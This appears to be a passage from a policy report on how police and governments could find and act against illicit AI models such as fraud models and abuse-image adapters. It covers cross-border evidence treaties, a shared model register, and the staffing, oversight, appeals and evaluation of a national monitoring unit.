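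The customer's name turns out to be false, but the server's logs show that the model came from the American platform. German police can ask the platform directly for the account's details and login addresses, which it may provide voluntarily. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) puts the success rate of EU requests to providers at 76% in 2024, the highest since the reports began. But Google and Meta received 82% of the requests in the sample, so the figure is a poor guide to how a small platform or GPU rental firm would respond. In the same report, 46% of judges and prosecutors said that a main problem was working out how and where to send a request.

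The private repository is harder to get. American law generally stops providers from giving stored content to foreign authorities, so Germany has to use mutual legal assistance (MLA), in which one government formally asks another to collect evidence. The request goes through a central office in each country to an American prosecutor, who asks a judge for a warrant. The evidence comes back by the same route. According to the European Commission, MLA takes an average of 10 months.

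Meanwhile, the login addresses lead to a Brazilian internet provider, and Germany needs a second MLA request to find out who used them. Brazilian law requires internet providers to keep connection logs for a year. If a login was six months old when Germany sent the request, the provider could delete the log four months before an average reply arrived. On the day they get the addresses, German police should therefore ask Brazil to preserve the logs.

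They should also send the Brazilian request without waiting for the American one. If the Swedish host takes 10 days, the platform takes 14 and each MLA request takes 300, the totals are:

MLA requests sent together: 10 + 14 + 300 = 324 days

MLA requests sent one after the other: 10 + 14 + 300 + 300 = 624 days

The seized customer list can be shared immediately with the other nine countries that have buyers. But a visit to one buyer may warn the others and the maker, so the police forces need to agree on a date before visiting anyone.

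### What each legal instrument can do

| Instrument | What it offers police | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Most kinds of evidence, through governments | In use, but slow |
| Budapest Convention | Fast preservation and a legal basis for MLA | In force, with 82 parties in June |
| Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention | Customer details directly from foreign providers | Four ratifications; needs five |
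| US CLOUD Act agreements | Content directly from American providers | In force with Britain and Australia; EU still negotiating |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Data directly from providers' contacts in 26 EU countries | In force, but many national laws are unfinished |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Evidence on serious crimes, through governments | Three ratifications; needs 40 |

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, has 82 parties. The Council of Europe has invited 13 more countries to join, according to its *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). A party has to preserve data quickly when another party asks, then keep it while considering a full request for mutual legal assistance (MLA). Countries vary in how well they can do this. By the end of 2025, only 54% of the world's states had specific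 powers to secure electronic evidence broadly in place, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* would let police order customer details directly from a provider in another country. It has 52 signatories, but only Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica have ratified it. One more ratification would bring it into force, but it still wouldn't apply in the Larch case, because Germany and the United States have signed but not ratified it and Brazil hasn't signed it.

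CLOUD Act agreements remove the American ban on giving content to a partner country's police. Britain's took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. British detectives investigating Larch could therefore serve a British order on the American platform, while their German colleagues waited months for the same repository. Britain's agreement covers offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and British police can't use it to target Americans or anyone in the United States. The EU has been negotiating its own agreement since September 2019, according to the Council of the EU's *Better access to e-evidence to fight crime*.

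The e-Evidence Regulation also depends on where a provider has its registered contact. By late July, only 11 EU countries had passed the accompanying national laws, HaystackID reports. Germany and Sweden were among them, but Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes significant gaps in the Netherlands. If Larch's server had been there, its host might have had no registered contact to receive the order, forcing Germany to use the slower European Investigation Order.

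Police also have to know that the new orders exist. In Europol and Eurojust's survey, 40% of police respondents were not at all familiar with the e-Evidence rules and only 8% were very familiar. A monitoring unit could save months by employing one person who knows which order to use and where to send it.

### The UN convention and its critics

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that ninety-six countries have signed it, but the United States has not. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists three countries that have ratified it: Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam.

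Its main attraction is its reach. China, Russia and India have signed it, and none of them belongs to the Budapest Convention. GI-TOC, which researches organised crime, says many signatories see it as an opportunity to improve cooperation.

Human-rights groups object that the convention could help governments pursue their critics. It covers sharing electronic evidence on any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government could set a five-year sentence for insulting the president, then ask another country for a journalist's messages.

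Supporters reply that the convention has a human-rights clause and lets a country refuse a request motivated by someone's political opinions. The final text is also much narrower than Russia wanted. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia sought offences such as "discrediting the authorities" and got a treaty on crimes such as hacking and fraud. These safeguards should work when the country receiving the request wants to use them, but they offer little protection to a journalist whose messages are stored in a country friendly to the requesting government.

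In January 2027, a UN meeting will consider whether to negotiate a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention that would add new crimes. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) explains that China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. China also wants to make companies potentially liable for supporting crimes that they "should have known" about. A hosting provider could then be liable for a customer's model that it had never looked at, whereas Britain's law on abuse-image generators protects hosts that don't know what they are hosting. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI and adds a catch-all for other harmful acts committed through computers.

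The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone creates new offences. Anjum and Abdalla agree, noting that the convention already applies to crimes committed with new technology. Their argument is persuasive for fraud, which is a crime with or without AI, but less so for models that generate abuse images, because many countries have no law against the model itself.

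### When the other country has no such crime

Many countries help with an investigation only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law, a requirement called dual criminality. A request about Larch should usually meet it, because nearly every country punishes fraud. The request should describe the fraudulent messages and the victims' losses, since a foreign court may not see why making a language model is a crime.

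The Budapest Convention requires countries to ban some criminal tools, but only those made for hacking and similar attacks on computers. The UN convention has the same limit. A country can therefore comply fully with both treaties and still have no offence that covers an adapter built to generate abuse images.

If Britain asks such a country about someone who only holds the adapter, the country may refuse. Police then lose the record they asked for, along with any payment or login address in it that might have supported a request to the next country. A rare offence can thus weaken a whole chain of requests, even when most of the countries in it would have helped.

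Police faced a similar problem in Operation Cumberland, a 2025 investigation in 19 countries into a platform distributing AI-generated CSAM. They identified nearly 300 users, but Europol said the lack of national laws made the work "exceptionally challenging for investigators", according to GI-TOC.

The e-Evidence Regulation relaxes the requirement that an act be a crime in both countries (dual criminality) for 32 categories of crime, including fraud, computer crime and the sexual exploitation of children. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, this exception applies only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country that issues the order. The EU's planned offence for AI tools that produce CSAM carries up to two years. Unless national parliaments choose a higher maximum, an EU country that hasn't yet created the offence could refuse to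 let a provider hand over content. A two-year maximum would also be too low for the offence to count as a serious crime under the UN convention.

Raising a sentence just to make evidence easier to get would make bad criminal law. If the suspect made the model, investigators can often base their request for evidence on the illegal training images instead.

Countries can also opt out of parts of a treaty. When Qatar ratified the UN convention, it rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and sharing intimate images without consent. Azerbaijan will not treat minor cases of making or possessing hacking tools as crimes. Investigators therefore need to check whether a country has joined and what reservations it has made.

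### The organisations that connect investigators

Europol's European Cybercrime Centre compares data from national police forces and helps them plan joint operations, but it cannot arrest anyone. Its Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce, based in The Hague, brings together officers from EU and other countries to choose cases and work on them side by side. In the Larch case, these officers could divide up the customer list and set the date for the arrests.

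INTERPOL connects police in 196 countries, including many outside Europol's network. Its Crimes Against Children Unit has a DevOps group that studies AI-generated CSAM. According to Europol, the group brings together police, Europol, charities and technology specialists. It is well suited to sharing knowledge about abuse-image adapters because its members include people who work with this material and people who understand the software.

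Every party to the Budapest Convention must also have a contact point available at any hour. The contact point can arrange for a provider to preserve data and can advise on local law. It is the right place for German police to send their urgent request about the Brazilian log.

For a long case, prosecutors from two or more countries can sign an agreement to form a joint investigation team. Members can then share evidence directly, without a new request each time. Germany and Sweden might form one if Larch's server led to several related services. A team would probably not be worth the paperwork for a single server, since a production order takes only 10 days.

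**Protecting undercover officers.** When several forces watch the same forum, one may start investigating another's undercover officer. To avoid this, police compare notes before they act, a process they call deconfliction. Agencies publish few details, but a simple version would work like this:

1. Each force gives a trusted coordinator, such as Europol, the usernames, payment addresses and servers in its case.

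2. The coordinator searches for matches without showing either force the other's list.

3. If there is a match, the coordinator puts the two case officers in touch, and they decide who should pause.

4. Both forces check again shortly before an arrest, because an officer may have started using a new name.

A monitoring unit should run the same check before it asks a platform to ban an account, since the ban could end another force's operation. The system protects only officers whose forces take part. Some forces will hold back their most sensitive names for fear of a leak, so the coordinator should see as little as possible. Forces could, for example, send it usernames hashed with a secret key, a method AI companies could also use to compare suspicious accounts.

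### Russia and China

If Larch's maker lived in Russia, German police would have little chance of an arrest. Russia never joined the Budapest Convention. Meduza reports that the Russian government plans to submit the UN convention to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations it hasn't yet specified. Even if Russia ratifies the convention, it could find grounds to refuse individual requests.

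Police can still act against assets outside Russia, such as a domain, a payment account or a rented server. They can also charge the suspect and wait for them to travel to a country willing to arrest them. Governments can sanction the businesses involved. An arrest may take years, so it makes sense to preserve the evidence well and prioritize protecting victims.

China has large model-sharing platforms and produces many of the best open-weight models, but its law forbids companies there from giving evidence or stored data to foreign police without official approval. Even a platform that wanted to help could break the law by answering a direct request. Foreign police have to ask the Chinese government, which may weigh the request against its relations with their country.

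Cooperation is most likely over abuse images. Distributing pornography is a crime in China, so a request about someone who sells such images should pass the dual-criminality test. Chinese platforms also ban sexual content, so a monitoring body can report an abuse-image adapter to them without requesting user data.

Whether the base model comes from China matters less, because a developer in any country would seldom have evidence about altered copies of its model. A Chinese developer could still help by publishing the hashes of its official files and giving examiners technical details that make altered copies easier to trace. Neither step would reveal anything about its users.

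### Who could keep a shared register?

A shared register would let an examiner in one country check whether another country had already identified a model as unlawful. Britain's AI Security Institute and similar bodies elsewhere are obvious candidates to keep it, because they know how to test models. Several governments launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024, although China was not a founding member.

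But the institutes mainly assess the risks of advanced models and are not police forces. They may have no legal right to hold an abuse-image generator, and developers might be less open with institutes that collect evidence for prosecutions. The register would also need legal judgments that the institutes are not qualified to make. In England, it is legal to possess a nudification adapter but not to supply one, so a single label of "illicit" would be wrong.

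Splitting the job between INTERPOL and the institutes would work better. INTERPOL, which already runs a database of abuse images for investigators, could keep the register's entries on unlawful models. The institutes could maintain the matching software and a library of fingerprints from well-known base models, which contains nothing illegal. If an examiner in Kenya found a suspicious adapter, the software could compare it with the register and, if it matched, give the examiner a police contact in the country where it had been found before.

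Each entry in the register should include the model file's hash, a fingerprint of its weights, the country that considers the model unlawful and the exact offence. It should also record who made that decision and when it is due for review. The register doesn't need to hold the model itself. Leaving it out would reduce the damage from a leak, although the hashes could still help someone search for the files.

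Lawful uncensored models don't belong on the register. A government might also add models whose output criticises it. INTERPOL could reject such entries because its constitution forbids it to involve itself in political matters, but someone would have to check them. Starting with models that generate abuse images would keep the checking manageable and avoid most political disputes.

### A treaty, common definitions or technical exchange

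A narrow treaty would give police the strongest basis for cooperation. A short protocol to the Budapest Convention could extend its ban on hacking tools to tools made to produce CSAM. Countries that joined would have matching offences and a duty to help one another. Negotiating it through the Council of Europe looks safer than through the UN, where AI talks would also have to deal with the Chinese and Russian proposals. But even a popular treaty can take years. The convention's Second Additional Protocol opened for signature in May 2022 and still lacks its fifth ratification.

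Countries could instead copy a common definition into their own laws without signing an agreement. Velasco, Flores Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Weaponizing Artificial Intelligence*, call for more consistent laws on AI and organised crime, and the new EU directive should make member states' laws on abuse-image tools more alike. A common definition would remove much of the dual-criminality problem, and each parliament could act when it was ready. However, it wouldn't oblige any country to answer another's request, and the definitions may diverge as parliaments amend them.

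Technical exchange is the easiest option because it needs little or no new law. Police, institutes and platforms could share hashes, testing methods and lists of new copies within weeks. Chinese platforms could take part without handing over user data. Shared hashes can help platforms remove files, but sharing them doesn't oblige anyone to identify the uploaders.

Governments should start with technical exchange, because copies of a model spread within days and legislation takes years. Those that also want prosecutions should agree on a definition of abuse-image tools, which are clearly harmful and have few lawful uses. A treaty would make more sense once a few dozen countries had outlawed these tools and could point to cross-border requests that had failed for lack of a treaty. Outlawing uncensored models in general worldwide would be a mistake, because it would give repressive governments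 another reason to demand people's data.

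## Staffing, oversight and testing of a monitoring unit

Countries can exchange hashes and testing methods only if each has people to produce and act on them. In Britain, police forces, AISI, the Internet Watch Foundation and several companies do some of this work, but no one is responsible for all of it.

### The staff and the cost

A national unit could start with about 24 people:

| Role | Staff | Main work |
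|---|---|---|
| Census engineers and analysts | 6 | Copy platforms' public records every week, sort them and check the results |
| Model examiners | 4 | Trace files to their parents, test them and prepare evidence |
| Covert officers | 6 | Join closed forums and make test purchases |
| Lawyers | 2 | Identify the offence, draft warrants and foreign requests |
| Company liaison desk | 4 | Send notices to platforms and hosts, receive reports from AI companies |
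| Head and evaluator | 2 | Set priorities and measure results |

These numbers are rough guesses. The census team should improve its filters before adding reviewers, since a weak filter can leave an analyst with months of false alarms to check. The evaluator should report to someone outside the unit, because its head will want the results to look good.

The Internet Watch Foundation offers the closest comparison with published accounts. CharityLens, a website that uses official charity returns, puts its staff at 70, apparently for the year to March 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* gives its spending that year as £6.15 million:

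£6.15 million / 70 ≈ £88,000 per employee

24 × £88,000 ≈ £2.1 million a year

AI engineers and undercover work probably cost more than reviewing web pages, so £3 million to £4 million is a safer guess.

Some of the staff will see abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation gives its analysts individual counselling and a yearly psychological assessment, according to its *Inspection Report 2022* (2022). Each day it transfers illegal files from analysts' computers to secure systems on a separate network, in one direction only, which limits what a dishonest employee could take. The files that model examiners handle would need the same protection, since an adapter fits easily on a memory stick.

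### The proposed AI crime taskforce

In March 2025, *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025) proposed an AI Crime Taskforce inside the National Crime Agency (NCA). The taskforce would collect data from police across Britain and record how criminals use AI. Burton wrote the report with researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025) describes a proposed taskforce that the Home Office would fund and the National Crime Agency's cyber crime unit would house. It would act as a single point of contact, keep a central database of misused AI tools and look for where criminals struggle to adopt AI. The institute's report also called for a working group on AI crime at Europol. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* adds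 that police intelligence should shape the tests that evaluators run on AI models. This is a good idea because evaluators may otherwise test for hypothetical crimes and miss the ones that victims report.

Each entry in the database should describe a particular use and the evidence for it. Criminals have probably misused every popular AI model, so a simple list of misused tools would soon include most of the industry. The taskforce's proposed host is better suited to handling fraud and hacking than abuse-image models, which would need child-protection investigators.

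The NCA promised to "closely examine" the proposal, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning*. The government doesn't appear to have created the taskforce since, but it has created other bodies that do parts of the job.

One is AISI's criminal misuse team, which the UK government announced in February 2025, before Burton's report came out, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The team works with the Home Office. It tests how much models help criminals, studies anonymised records of AI use, and asks crime experts to play offenders, according to the AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* It also planned to test consumer apps built on other companies' models. That is close to examining a service such as Larch, the hypothetical fraud model, but the team does research and does not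 investigate suspects.

The Online Crime Centre, which opened in April 2026, is more operational. The UK government's *New disruption unit launched in crackdown on fraud* describes a centre where police, intelligence agencies, banks, phone networks and technology companies find and shut down the accounts, websites and phone numbers that fraudsters use. Markson (2026) reported in *Home Office and NCA to lead new online crime squad* that the two bodies lead the centre, with permanent staff and people from partner organisations. The government had provided £31 million by 3 December, when a minister said the centre was "still developing", according to the Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan launched* (2026). None of these announcements gives staff numbers. The centre could help close Larch's website, but abuse-image adapters fall outside its work on fraud.

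PoliceAI, a national hub announced in June 2026, helps police use AI in their own investigations and paperwork, which could free up 3,000 officers, according to IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026). Despite its name, its purpose is not to monitor AI development.

When an MP asked in November 2025 about crimes involving open-source AI, a Home Office minister pointed to existing laws and an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill (Parallel Parliament, *Crime*, 2025). Laws are necessary, but someone also has to look for illicit models.

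### Police, cyber agency, AI institute or hotline?

| Home | Powers | Skills | Trust | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Arrests, warrants, undercover work | Strong on investigation, probably short of AI engineers | Hobbyist developers may be wary | Quick in emergencies, slower to hire |
| Cyber agency | Secret operations, including abroad | Strong on networks and hacking | Outsiders can check very little | Quick, but evidence may not reach court |
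| AI security institute | None over suspects | Strongest at testing models | Good with AI companies | Quick to test, unable to enforce |
| Independent hotline | Can send notices but not search or arrest | Strong on judging images | Good with platforms, weaker with civil-liberties groups | Quick to get a file removed |

A cyber agency is the weakest candidate. Britain's National Cyber Force draws its staff from the intelligence agencies and the defence ministry and has a £5 billion commitment up to 2030 (Martin, 2026, *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force*). It could disrupt a server in a country that ignores warrants. But British courts generally can't hear evidence from intercepted communications, and a secretive force would struggle to reassure lawful developers that it wasn't watching them.

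The AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. AI companies also give it early access to their models. They might share less if its examiners became police investigators, so AISI should lend technical experts to the monitoring unit and leave investigations to others.

The hotline model has the best record of handling a large volume of material. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed that 311,610 contained or led to abuse images, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. A person assesses every report. The foundation has been allowed to search for material itself since 2014, according to its *Where Our Reports Come From*, and its own searches produced 63% of the reports it assessed in 2024. A monitoring unit that waited for the public to report suspicious adapters would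 probably miss most of them.

The foundation's 210 members, mostly companies, pay much of its £7 million income, while the Home Office gave £526,000 in the year to March 2025. Industry representatives hold three of the 11 seats on its board. This arrangement gives technology companies a reason to cooperate, but a platform that hosts suspicious models shouldn't be able to influence the body that judges them.

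Critics also object that a private charity can get material blocked without a judge's approval. Open Rights Group's *Informal Censorship* cites a block that disrupted access to Wikipedia across Britain in 2008, and the charity's habit of taking on new duties. That habit is especially relevant here, because a hotline that began with abuse-image adapters could come under pressure to cover uncensored text models, and then models that a minister merely dislikes.

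Splitting the work seems best. The NCA could employ the covert officers, lawyers and liaison desk, borrow examiners from AISI and ask the foundation to assess images. A university could run the census, which needs no police powers and depends on developers' goodwill, and refer only suspected crimes to the police. Handovers cause delays, so the university would need a contact who answers the same day when a child may be in danger.

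### What to leave to companies and researchers

Private firms can build search software, maintain fingerprint libraries and survey public pages. Only the state should run undercover operations against suspects or decide to prosecute. Outside organisations should hold illegal files only if the law clearly protects them.

Security firms can profit from alarming findings, so the unit should pay them a fixed fee instead of a fee per threat. It should also require the full list of findings and a hand-checked random sample. These terms would have exposed the missing accuracy checks in the 10a Labs survey before anyone relied on its figures.

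Private funding can also influence a unit's priorities. Lloyds Banking Group was the first organisation to help fund the Online Crime Centre, and the National Crime Agency's *National Economic Crime Centre Annual Report 2025–26* thanks private organisations for money, expertise and seconded staff. Banks care about fraud because it costs them money, but children whose pictures are used to train adapters have no such sponsor, so public money should pay for monitoring that misuse.

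Academics have no general research defence for holding an abuse-image generator, so the unit should ask them to send a file's address and hash, never the file. Police should also avoid asking a researcher to befriend a seller. This could make the researcher a covert source who needs formal authorisation, and might put them in danger if the seller found out.

A monitoring unit may also be tempted to buy personal information from data brokers, companies that collect and sell it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that American police generally need a warrant to get a week's worth of a suspect's location records from a phone company. American agencies have since bought similar data from brokers without one. A monitoring unit should not buy data that it would need a warrant to demand. Otherwise, the warrant requirement would protect people only when their data was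 not for sale. Brokers may also sell stolen passwords or chat logs of uncertain origin, which a defence lawyer could easily challenge as evidence.

### Protecting lawful developers

The census has to include lawful uncensored models, but the unit should count them without keeping files on their makers, who have done nothing wrong. The census could replace account names with codes, and a lawyer outside the census team could hold the list that matches codes to names. An analyst who suspected a crime would write down the offence and the evidence, and the lawyer would release that one name. Analysts could still look up a public page, but a log of searches would reveal it. The rules should also forbid officers from joining developers' private groups just because the members discuss removing refusals.

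The usual rules on surveillance authorisations and warrants still apply, and may cover following one person across several sites even if every page is public.

**Deletion.** The monitoring unit should set a time limit for keeping personal data. The Internet Watch Foundation deletes the personal data in a rejected complaint after 90 days, according to its *Complaints* page. The unit could use the same schedule to delete the key that links coded descriptions to lawful developers' names, but keep the descriptions for later searches. It has to keep evidence in a criminal case until the last appeal ends.

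A retired High Court judge led the foundation's 2022 inspection, with specialists in computer security, psychology and police databases. They found that quality checkers looked at almost every decision and intervened in 8% to 10% of them, mostly over technical errors. The inspection took two days and came three years after the previous one. A unit with undercover officers needs to be inspected more often, and the inspectors should choose their own sample of cases, including ones the unit dropped.

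**Appeals.** The foundation's appeal process has several useful features. A senior analyst who wasn't involved reassesses the material, then the police review it, and a tribunal can make a final decision. Hosting companies, publishers and ordinary internet users can all appeal, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *URL List Policy and Blocking Good Practice*. But the tribunal stage alone could take about 100 days after the person gives notice:

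5 + 14 + 14 + 7 days for written arguments, then two months for a decision ≈ 100 days

That is too slow for a developer whose lawful model has disappeared from every major platform. A new reviewer should answer within five working days, and an outside panel within another 14. Any correction should go to foreign police forces as well as platforms.

The 2022 inspectors noted that nobody had ever used the foundation's appeal against a removal notice. Mistakes may have been rare, and people who publish abuse images have good reason not to complain. Some people may also not have known they could appeal, since Open Rights Group says companies often blocked pages without explanation. A model-monitoring unit will deal with many more lawful developers, so it should tell them about its decisions as soon as doing so won't endanger an investigation.

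### Planting test models

An outside evaluator can test the unit by uploading harmless models that look suspicious. One might be an adapter trained on pictures of teapots, with a description that hints at a banned use. Others could have no description, or be compressed copies of a test file that the unit has already flagged. The evaluator should also include ordinary models with alarming names to see whether the unit wrongly accuses their makers.

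A few senior people at the platform and the unit need to know about the test, so that they can stop it before police seek a search warrant or a platform bans a genuine user. Nobody who searches for models should know about it. If the engineers design the test themselves, they will probably use the same words in the descriptions as in their searches.

Suppose the unit finds 40 of 50 planted models. Its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. If eight of the ten models it missed had no description, the engineers know they need to improve detection of models without one.

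The evaluator should also measure the time from upload to detection, and include the models that the unit never found. In a smaller test with ten models, for example, the unit might find six after 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 9 days, and still not have found the other four after two months. The median would be 2.5 days for the six models it found, but seven days for all ten. If the evaluator reported only the first figure, a unit would look faster if it missed more of the models that are hard to find.

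### Estimating how many models nobody found

The unit can use capture–recapture to estimate how many real illicit models exist, which planted models can't show. Biologists use this method to count animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one survey finds 400 unlawful models and an independent one finds 300, with 120 on both lists. The second survey found 120 of the first survey's 400, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all unlawful models, its 300 models are 30% of the total:

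400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000 models in total

400 + 300 − 120 = 580 found by at least one survey

1,000 − 580 = 420 missed by both, or 42%

Counting only chance error, the 95% confidence interval for the total is roughly 880 to 1,110. The error can be much larger if the surveys weren't independent.

If both surveys searched for the same words, the estimate of 1,000 would cover only models whose descriptions contain those words. If the descriptions of another 500 models lacked them, the true total would be 1,500, and the surveys would have missed 920, or 61%.

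The estimate is too low even if each survey finds a few models in other ways. Imagine that 1,000 models exist and half have frank descriptions. Each survey finds 60% of the frank half and 10% of the rest, or 350 models. About 185 are on both lists, because both surveys tend to find the same easy ones:

350 × 350 / 185 ≈ 660

That figure is about a third too low. The surveys by 10a Labs and by Lin and colleagues both relied heavily on keywords, so combining their lists would probably produce the same kind of error.

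A better second list might come from police seizures. It should include only files that were also on public platforms, because private files could never have appeared in the census and would make the estimate too high. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If analysts fail to recognise 20 of the 120 shared models because the copies have new names, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,200, so they should match models by their weights as well as their names.

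### Measuring what removal achieves

Thirty days after a platform removes a model, the evaluator should check whether an ordinary user could still get it. Suppose the unit has 100 abuse-image adapters removed and copies of 35 are still available a month later. The main result is that 35% remained available, because the number of removals doesn't account for copies. The evaluator has to search the same sites for the same length of time each month, because a less thorough search could find fewer copies and make the removals look more effective than they were. The search won't find private copies, so the true share is probably higher.

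Hotlines already study how quickly removed material reappears on other websites. The Internet Watch Foundation's 2025 report covers this, according to MLex's *EU hosts 63% of world’s CSAM webpages, IWF says in 2025 report* (2026).

The number of illicit models available might fall for reasons unrelated to the monitoring unit. Comparing the trend with that of a category the unit doesn't target helps separate the unit's effect from other causes. The comparison category should be lawful, because police can't leave abuse-image adapters online for an experiment.

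Suppose the number of abuse-image adapters on several platforms falls from 200 to 140 in a year, or 30%. Over the same year, adapters that imitate drawing styles fall from 1,000 to 850, or 15%, because one platform has made uploading harder. Without the unit, the abuse-image adapters might also have fallen by 15%:

200 × 0.85 = 170 expected

(170 − 140) / 170 ≈ 18%

The unit's work would then explain a fall of about 18% rather than 30%. This estimate is reasonable only if the two categories had followed similar trends beforehand. It would also be wrong if makers relabelled abuse-image adapters as drawing styles, which would lower one count and raise the other. With several years of weekly data, the unit could use the kind of regression Vu and colleagues applied to booters.

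The evaluator needs to start collecting data before the unit removes anything. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) opened its first international reporting portal in 2013 but didn't commission an independent evaluation of the portals until 2025, according to Altai Consulting's *Evaluation of IWF Reporting Portals*. After 12 years, it is hard to work out what would have happened without them.

### Signs that the unit is failing

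A unit that measures its success by the number of removals may be achieving very little. The minister responsible for the Online Crime Centre cited the removal of 50,000 fraudulent accounts and 5,000 websites as early successes, but did not say in the same passage how many came back. Booter attacks recovered after the December 2022 seizures and in some data sets exceeded their earlier level, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post about the research by Vu and colleagues.

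Counting the models found can also mislead, because a unit that hires more analysts will find more models even if the supply is shrinking. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed about 6% more reports in 2025 than in 2024. Its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* warns readers not to treat the findings as a measure of how common child sexual abuse material is worldwide. A monitoring unit should print the same warning beside its own totals.

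Several other signs should worry an inspector:

- Most of the unit's notices concern lawful models, or platforms reject a growing share of them.
- Analysts have used the same search terms for months, while the planted models they miss all have blank descriptions.
- The unit has a long list of text models and almost no cases involving abuse-image adapters.
- No developer has ever appealed, and the unit can't show that it told them how.
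- Officers keep collecting names from forums but seldom identify a maker or protect a victim.
- The unit asks for power over a new category of models before it has measured its effect on the first.
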